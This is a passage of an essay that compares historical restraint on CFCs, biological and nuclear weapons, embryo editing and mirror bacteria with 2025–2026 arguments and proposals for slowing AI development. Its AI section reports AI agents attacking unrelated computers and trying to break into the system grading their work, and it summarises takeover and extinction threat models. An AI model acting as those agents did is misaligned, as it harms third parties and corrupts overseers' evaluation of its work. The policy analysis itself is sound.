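The American calculation was also less selfish than it looks, because it included more than five million skin cancer deaths expected by 2165 without controls, many of them among people not yet born in 1987. Sunstein notes that officials chose a low discount rate, which suggests some concern for future generations, though only of Americans. But even if only a fiftieth of the benefit from acting alone went to people already alive, that share would exceed the cost.

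Other countries had weaker reasons to join. Britain earned a lot of foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened to Imperial Chemical Industries, a large producer. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of the CFCs. Skin cancer also mainly threatens people with light skin. The treaty therefore gave developing countries ten extra years and an initial $400 million to help them change, and imposed trade sanctions on countries that broke the rules. The payments were fair, because rich countries had caused the problem. They were also in the rich countries' interest, since their cuts would have achieved little if production had moved abroad.

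DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, shows how hard it is to identify a motive. One of its executives had told senators that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative", but in 1986 the company supported an international freeze. By then scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and American consumers had turned against aerosol sprays. DuPont had also made progress on substitutes, which it could sell worldwide if other countries gave up CFCs too. Sunstein thinks public relations and commercial opportunity both probably mattered, but says the company's reasons remain unclear.

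The United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, became one of the main obstacles to a climate agreement, while Britain and other European countries that had resisted controls on CFCs supported controls on greenhouse gases. These reversals are hard to explain by saying that some countries have a stronger conscience about the environment.

Sunstein thinks many of the countries that ratified the Kyoto Protocol gave up less than they seemed to. Germany agreed to cut its emissions to 8% below their 1990 level, but the collapse of industry in the former East Germany had already reduced them by 10%. Russia promised only to stay at its 1990 level when its emissions were already 30% below it. President George W. Bush called Kyoto unfair because it exempted China and India. But the Senate had unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, which also gave developing countries easier terms,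 so unfairness was probably not the only objection.

By the same estimates, Kyoto was a bad bargain even for the world, with benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion, mainly because it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. It is therefore not a clear case of selfishness wrecking a good agreement. Sunstein believes a better-designed treaty would be in the world's interest. He also warns that the figures reflect what officials believed at the time and may be wrong. The Stern Review, for example, put the eventual damage from climate change at between 5% and 20% of world output, far above the estimates that had influenced American officials.

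Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replies that Sunstein underestimates how much ozone depletion and climate change differ, since a much broader set of human activities causes climate change. A few companies made CFCs, and they could switch to other products, while nearly everyone burns fossil fuels.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) gives both self-interested and moral reasons. Nixon said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is a reason for any army to avoid them, since an epidemic could reach its own side. He also said they might harm the health of future generations. He hoped to set an example, because mankind already held "too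 many of the seeds of its own destruction".

The military case for giving up biological weapons was that the United States already had nuclear weapons, which were far more reliable. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon saying that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that Nixon also wanted to keep poorer countries from acquiring a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, so by giving them up Nixon was sending other governments the misleading message that they were not worth having. He was also facing criticism at home and abroad over the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

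The treatment of chemical weapons supports this reading. In the same statement, Nixon promised only not to use lethal chemical weapons first, and the United States kept its stocks. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two separately. If horror at cruel weapons had been decisive, the United States would have given up nerve gas too. But the two kinds of weapon differ morally as well as militarily, because nerve gas, unlike an infectious disease, does not spread from the battlefield to people in other countries.

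Nixon supported a British draft treaty, and in 1972 governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. According to the State Department's history, Nixon's announcement was supposed to prepare the way for the Senate to approve this convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate did not approve either until December 1974.

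The convention has no system of inspection. Nixon had said that American intelligence would watch for enemies who did not observe "these rational restraints". The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted its existence in 1992.

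The United States had decided that biological weapons were useless to it, so it could comply with the ban without inspection. The Soviet leaders thought the weapons were useful and that they could keep them secretly. Some Soviet scientists also believed they were only keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He had no way to check, because the treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other.

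The moral norm against biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme, but it led Soviet leaders to hide and deny the work. A secret arsenal is harder to test, and a government that denies having one can't use it to threaten anybody. No government today openly claims a right to such weapons.

### Who may have nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons relied on an appeal to survival. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told a United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His plan built on earlier proposals by American officials. It would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear work, with inspectors and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspection afterwards.

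Each side's proposal required the other to trust it during the dangerous period while the plan took effect. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its work while the Americans still had the only bombs. The Soviet plan required the Americans to give up their advantage before they could see what the Soviet Union was building. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Both countries had an interest in avoiding a nuclear war, but that didn't give either a reason to go first. Stalin also probably would not have given up his project on any terms.

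Nine years later, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine scientists made a broader appeal. Russell had first described the danger in a BBC broadcast in December 1954, and according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement by scientists would be a crucial first step. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) asks readers to set aside their politics and think of themselves as members of a species that might die out. It then appeals to readers' concern for their own survival and their families, saying that the word "mankind" feels vague and that people hardly realise the danger is "to themselves and their children and their grandchildren".

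The Russell-Einstein Manifesto argued that a ban on hydrogen bombs could not be expected to survive the start of a war. Both sides would start making the bombs, because a side that had them would defeat one that didn't. The manifesto concluded that people had to give up war itself, and accept limits on national sovereignty to do it. It still welcomed a ban as a first step, because each side would have less reason to fear a surprise attack if it believed the other had sincerely carried out the ban.

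No government gave up war, but the Russell-Einstein Manifesto led to a meeting of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, as Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* recounts. A series of conferences followed, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss how to control nuclear weapons. The manifesto also shaped Russell's later argument with Sidney Hook about whether survival should come first.

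The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much less. It recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return they received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The two superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and most other countries wanted to keep it from their neighbours. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them now, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

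The treaty was not the only cause of this. MP-IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* points out that American promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia also gave those countries less reason to build nuclear weapons, although the United States made the promises to strengthen its own side in the Cold War. Sweden and Switzerland, which once expected to acquire nuclear weapons, gave up the idea without such a promise.

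The bargain was unequal from the beginning, and many countries came to believe that the promise of disarmament had been broken. In 2017, campaigners helped win the support of 122 states for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes the treaty's justification as the devastating humanitarian consequences of using these weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined, nor have most countries that rely on American protection.

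A country with no bomb and no powerful ally cannot deter a nuclear attack, so a strong norm against nuclear weapons is the best protection it can get. The treaty's members therefore have both moral and self-interested reasons to support it. The nuclear powers believe that their weapons protect them, and the treaty gives them nothing in exchange for giving them up.

### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence, the usual explanation, holds that a country that used one might suffer the same in return, but this can't explain why nuclear powers have also held back against enemies who could not retaliate. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) gives several examples. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea, when its arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one, or in Vietnam, where it chose to lose a humiliating war instead. Britain didn't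 use them against Argentina in 1982, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons, meaning a shared belief that using them is wrong and not just a pattern of non-use. She doesn't claim that the taboo was the only cause of restraint or even the main one, but she thinks the record can't be explained without it. Survey experiments have found only a weak taboo among the American public, but much of Tannenwald's evidence comes from what leaders told one another in private.

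In 1953, President Eisenhower was looking for a way to end the Korean War and thought nuclear weapons should count as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" around them had to be destroyed. But Dulles conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the state of world opinion at the time. Neither man shared the moral objection to using nuclear weapons, but both had to take into account that other people held it.

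The taboo was still weak. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a plan that included nuclear attacks on China if peace talks failed. The Chinese agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo made it harder to use nuclear weapons casually, which left time for other developments.

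By the time of the Vietnam War, many officials had come to hold the belief themselves. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official American policy was to threaten first use. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, proposed devices in which a nuclear explosion would only propel ordinary explosives or metal at the target. State Department planners rejected even these, including a version that would have set off the nuclear explosion inside the United States.

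McNamara insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with the US decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and that using them would have been militarily undesirable and morally unacceptable. Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible, because public opinion influenced so much else about the war.

Nixon is a clearer case. In 1969 his advisers prepared a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, which may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests against the war in October, a month before he renounced biological weapons. Nixon bombed Cambodia in secret, and Tannenwald sees little reason to think he would have refrained from using small nuclear weapons if he could have hidden that too. In the ring test, hiding the explosion would have removed Nixon's reason to hold back but not McNamara's, if McNamara's account is true.

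American leaders may also have had other reasons for not using nuclear weapons. In Vietnam, they also feared a wider war with China. In the Gulf War of 1991, they expected to win with conventional weapons. Tannenwald answers that calling conventional weapons the obvious alternative already assumes that nuclear weapons belong in a separate category. But a government could also prefer conventional weapons because they do less damage to land its own troops must cross. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that deterrence and moral norms each work in several ways, so it is misleading to treat them simply as competing explanations.

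The taboo also does not guarantee that nuclear weapons will never be used. In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) thinks most of the nuclear threats that the media attributed to Russia after its invasion of Ukraine were not serious. But he finds evidence that in the autumn of 2022 Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian advances.

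Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* explains that the nuclear taboo grew partly because of a worldwide grassroots movement against the bomb. American governments resisted the taboo for years. The taboo may also lead people to object less to other weapons, because they reserve their horror for nuclear ones. In Vietnam the United States dropped conventional bombs with the combined explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

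### Editing the genes that children inherit

Editing the genes of an embryo changes nearly every cell of the child, including those that pass genes on to later generations. In March 2015, as new methods made this easier, one group of scientists called in the journal *Nature* for researchers to stop editing human embryos, and another discouraged any attempt to produce a child from an edited embryo. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to produce such a child until researchers had solved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions for developing that technology.

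The danger of editing babies' genes was to the child, who might suffer from a change in the wrong place or an edit that reached only some cells, and who could not agree to the risk. Nobody argued that edited babies might end the human race. The scientists had a moral reason for restraint, since the harm would fall on someone else. They also had a self-interested reason, because several of those who wrote in *Nature* were developing treatments that alter genes only in the patient, and feared that a public outcry over edited babies would damage their field.

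In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Safer ways to protect them from infection already existed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself whether to allow the practice, provided it gave notice and consulted its public. No treaty followed. A 2020 survey of 96 countries with relevant policies found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

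In May 2025, three international organisations of researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Meanwhile, American start-ups were raising money to pursue the technique. An informal norm among scientists may be enough while only a few laboratories have the skill and all of them value their colleagues' respect. It is less likely to restrain a company whose investors and customers want the product.

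If gene editing became as safe as ordinary conception, the strongest objection to it would disappear, and the argument from consent would lose much of its force, because no child consents to its genes. Two other objections would remain, that rich parents might buy advantages for their descendants and that society might become less willing to accept people with disabilities. These are better reasons to regulate who may use the technique, and for what, than to ban its use to prevent a fatal disease. The demand for broad agreement would also remain, but its supporters would have to explain why society should have a say in this decision when it leaves most other decisions about having children to parents.

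### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules differ in shape from their mirror images, as a left hand differs from a right. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one.

Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. If the organism could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists weren't certain of this, and thought making such a cell was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new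 evidence showed it would be safe.

This case for restraint is almost entirely about survival. A mirror bacterium that escaped would threaten its maker as much as anyone else, so the reason to stop passes the ring test. Stopping also meant giving up little. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already produce many of them without a living cell. In the five-actor model, this is the case in which going ahead is worth only 1.

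Some of the authors had been working towards mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project to build a mirror cell after discussing the dangers with other scientists. She lost part of her research, but she would have gained little by continuing if the warning was right. Her decision is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter, though it can't show whether she was thinking of her own safety or everyone's.

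In 2025, scientists discussed the warning at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. No treaty bans the work, so restraint still depends on researchers and their funders.

Deciding where to stop is harder. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Laboratories that wanted such a ribosome would face a collective action problem, because together they could bring a mirror bacterium within reach even though none of them wanted to make it. The warning would then have to restrain people who had something to gain from the work. An argument based on survival also cannot restrain someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

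### When interest was enough

Self-interest was enough to motivate restraint when an actor expected to lose more from a technology than it gained, even if others carried on with it. This was true of CFCs for the United States, biological weapons for a country with a nuclear arsenal, and mirror bacteria for scientists who accept the warning about their dangers. In all three cases, people began to hold back before any treaty required it.

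When restraint was easy, it was usually because a substitute existed. Companies could replace CFCs, and most parents who carry a genetic disease can have embryos tested instead of edited. The nuclear powers, however, see no substitute for deterrence. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all, and it did so as the threats it had feared were receding.

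Moral arguments influenced powerful states most when ignoring them would have harmed those states' interests. Eisenhower and Nixon held back from using the bomb partly because other people's moral convictions would have made its use politically damaging. Such convictions can restrain a leader who does not share them only if many people sincerely hold them and can see what the leader does. Claims of fairness also helped bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol, but rich countries had their own reasons to listen to those claims.

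Moral arguments failed when a country could hide its activities, as the Soviet Union did, or believed that its security depended on the weapon. Appeals to survival failed in similar circumstances. Baruch's audience had good reason to fear nuclear war, but each side was more afraid of being defenceless.

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had kept its nuclear ones. If the nuclear powers accepted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, they would need another way to deter a biological attack, and the 1972 convention banning biological weapons still has no inspectors.

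## The reasons given for slowing AI

In 2026, many people who build AI joined the campaigners who wanted to slow it down, and the leaders of the United States and China discussed its dangers with each other. Their reasons and proposals differ, with the proposals ranging from a halt lasting decades to a hotline for reporting accidents.

### Survival

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity will die out if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, as do Scher and colleagues, who published their draft treaty in November 2025 to show how governments could prevent human extinction.

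In Scher and colleagues' short version of the argument, engineers use an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until an AI performs well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the system's aims from those numbers or set them by hand. AI systems are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Companies haven't even solved easier problems, such as preventing users from tricking a model into breaking its rules.

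This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence built today. It doesn't show that such a system would almost certainly kill everyone, but the treaty doesn't depend on that. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance is enough. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. (The other 62% evidently thought it less likely or gave no such figure.)

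The proposed treaty would ban training any new AI with more than 10^24 calculations and require official approval above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025, each took at least four times the upper limit to train, so nobody could train another like them, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 of the leading AI chips of the time, about $500,000 worth, would have to keep them in a monitored building. The treaty would also ban some research into better algorithms, and inspectors would enforce this by interviewing scientists and relying on whistleblowers. If sanctions failed, the member states could disrupt a country's project.

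The argument from survival applies to any government, whatever its values. Scher and colleagues hope that people with other worries, such as mass unemployment or war, will also support a halt. That would make the coalition larger, but its members would disagree about when to end the halt. Learning how to control superintelligence might satisfy people who feared extinction, but it would give people who feared for their jobs more reason to worry.

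The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, also requires strong public buy-in. The draft treaty has no such requirement. An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, so those two governments could decide when the rest of the world was safe enough.

The Future of Life Institute's poll also supports caution more than it supports the public's right to decide. The 64% of Americans who wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement may be content to let scientists decide.

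### The ability to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They warned that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the systems might advance faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical tools or institutions to slow everyone at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools and institutions.

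One argument for developing the means to slow AI, without calling for a slowdown yet, is that they are valuable even if they are never needed, much as a fire escape is valuable in a building that never burns. If there is a 10% chance that governments will need to slow AI, and being able to do so would then be worth $1 trillion, having the means is worth $100 billion today. If the chance is only 1%, it is still worth $10 billion, which may well be more than it would cost to develop ways of counting chips and inspecting data centres. But a government that can monitor every large computer could also use that power for other purposes.

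John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such knowledge matters if the companies are in an assurance game. An OpenAI researcher who would welcome a slower race can now see that senior people at rival companies might welcome it too. But signing a statement is much easier than giving up a lead, so the signatures are weak evidence of what those companies would do.

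The signatories gave very different reasons in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to survive, because no company will stop by itself. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thought the liberties of the free world and everyone's prosperity depended on American support. Laura Weidinger of Google worried that a mindless race would not serve the public interest. All three could support developing the tools, but they might disagree about when to use them.

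Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later went further than the statement he had signed. He wrote that no laboratory had made its systems safe enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had agreed on common safety standards.

### Amodei's change of mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. But in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". His reason was that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue, because AI was so valuable and nobody had a way to make them stop.

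Amodei gave two reasons for his new position. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

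In the laboratory game described earlier, groups that suffered small losses were no better at preventing the large one. Amodei's reaction shows that some people do learn from minor accidents, but he runs a company that studies such failures. It is harder to say whether governments will react the same way.

Amodei also had a new answer to the question of what people would do with more time. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out attacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's systems are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's case for a short pause once a capable system exists.

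His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

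Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators can reveal whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't slow it down, so the part of the plan that would slow AI still depended on other companies and governments.

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing its development of AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already supported the ability to slow down, according to a comment that the Google researcher Stephanie Chan added to the July statement. At the end of September, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies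 therefore have a moral obligation to keep their word, and perhaps a reputation to protect, but they face no set penalty for breaking it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that independent evaluators had started work at Anthropic. It also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators at every leading company, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither possible nor desirable, and still wanted to restrict exports of AI chips to China. So his opinion of authoritarian governments had changed little since January, but he had become more afraid of going at full speed and more hopeful about what researchers could do with extra time.

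### How much delay a lead can buy

Amodei's objection from January applies to the second step of his own plan. If only democratic countries slow down, China may overtake them. He replies that they can slow down without losing their lead, but whether they can depends on how large the lead is.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind. If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept advancing at the full American rate, China would catch up after a year, and by then the Americans would have delayed their own progress by six months. If the Americans slowed to three quarters speed instead, China would need two years to catch up, but the delay would still be six months. A six-month lead is therefore too short for the year or two of delay that Amodei wants.

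Export controls could let American companies slow down for a time before China caught up. If a shortage of chips held China to three quarters of the full American speed while American companies went at half speed, China would catch up after two years, and American development would have been delayed by one year. Slowing down would also be easier if Chinese companies depended on copying American models, because a slower American pace would leave them less to copy. *America First* starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a leading model, and raises the question of whether the country could slow down alone.

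A country can also accept more delay if being overtaken would harm it less. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the education writer Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better AI model doesn't give a country more factories, energy or allies. And if AI became so powerful that none of these mattered, it is unclear why Americans should expect to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that people exaggerate the value of winning the race.

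### Companies that gain from a slowdown

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects to letting Amodei set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has claimed that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

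Some forms of slowdown can protect the leading company. Suppose the leader's AI is at level 10 and a rival's is at level 8, and each improves by two levels a year. A speed limit of one level a year would keep the leader two levels ahead, and the rival would take two years instead of one to reach level 10. If there were a ceiling at level 12 instead, the leader would have to stop after a year and the rival would catch up a year later. The leader should therefore prefer the speed limit, and the rival the ceiling. Amodei proposes speed limits, and says companies could slow down together without giving up their commercial advantage.

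This is a reason for people without a stake in the result to choose the form of the limit and check that companies obey it. He may still be sincere, just as Kant's shopkeeper may be honest even though fair prices are good for business. His argument may also be right, since companies can profit from a policy that protects everyone.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different doubt, about Amodei's claim that Anthropic encourages a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts good safety practices attracts talented employees and its rivals have to copy it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this can happen, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same, and that even its own safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field,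 but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

The two agree about some of the legal details. Amodei wants American states to stay free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with safety rules to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that supported regulation only to protect itself would probably want the opposite, so this is some evidence that he means what he writes, if Anthropic asks legislators for the same terms.

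### Human dignity

Pope Leo XIV bases his argument about AI on the belief that every person is made in the image of God and has equal dignity. He makes this argument in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or papal letter setting out Catholic teaching, dated 15 May. The letter opens with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city.

He considers AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance. His concerns include responsibility and transparency in governing it, the dignity of work, people's dependence on technology, and the use of AI in weapons. He asks for an economy that values human dignity, an alliance to educate people for the digital age, and a return to dialogue and diplomacy between states.

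Dignity can be grounds for objecting to a technology that endangers nobody's life. Suppose a perfectly safe AI did every job better than people could, and its owners kept all the profits. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would give no reason to object, but anyone who thinks work is part of a dignified life would have one. This objection passes the outsider test because it would remain if the losses fell entirely on foreigners, and it passes the ring test because it would remain if nobody could find out who had caused them.

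Dignity gives clearer guidance on how to use AI than on how fast to develop it. People who lose their work in five years have the same dignity as people who lose it in ten, though a slower change would give workers more time to prepare. A sick person might also appeal to dignity in asking for a cure sooner. One of the encyclical's principles, the universal destination of goods, implies that the benefits of AI should reach everyone. This is a reason to share cures widely, and it makes delaying AI harder to justify if the poor would have received those cures without the delay.

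Another of its principles is subsidiarity, which means that a larger authority should leave to smaller ones whatever they can do for themselves. A world treaty to prevent superintelligence is consistent with this principle, because no country can protect itself alone from a superintelligence that another country builds. Schools and employers can decide for themselves how to use ordinary AI, so the principle leaves those decisions to them.

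### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, on a state visit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

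Each country has a selfish reason to want such a channel. If an American AI system escaped control and attacked Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government might take it for an act of war. A quick explanation would protect both countries, and neither would have to give up anything in the race. The Chinese government might not believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

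The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and China's official record of the meeting gives little more detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

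Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a much narrower promise that might still let a drone choose its own target in a small attack. As late as 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

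Keeping humans in charge of major attacks may be in each country's interest whatever the other does, because a government that let an AI start a war could end up in one it didn't want. If so, a promise to do so would need little inspection. A country might still be tempted to break it for the sake of speed, since a country whose weapons waited for a human decision might lose to one whose weapons didn't. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI, and in the same interview said American companies needed to keep their lead.

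China has also warned about AI while refusing to slow down. In September, its minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that the government rejected American calls for a slowdown. In mid-November, the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* published an article warning that AI might improve itself explosively, develop goals at odds with what people expected, and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about such a risk in a Chinese publication this authoritative. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it for the journal's own view.

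The minister's and the journal's warnings give different reasons for restraint. If Chinese leaders mainly fear for the regime, they can censor AI systems at home while still trying to build the most powerful ones. Fear for human survival would give them a reason to stop dangerous projects in both countries.

The United States could bargain for a slowdown by threatening to tighten its chip export controls if China refused to accept inspected limits on AI, and offering to relax them if China agreed. But a threat works only if complying avoids the punishment. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. If the United States keeps its controls whatever China does, they may slow China down but give it no reason to accept limits.

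The threat may also weaken with time. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to produce its own. He thought China was many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has something to bargain with.

Neither meeting produced an agreement to slow AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

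### If the risk were a tenth as large

Estimates of the risk from AI vary so widely that any of them could easily be ten times too high. Whether a proposal would still be justified after such an error depends on its downsides and on how much its justification relies on the estimate. The greatest harm from delay may be the loss of lives that better medicine would have saved. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.

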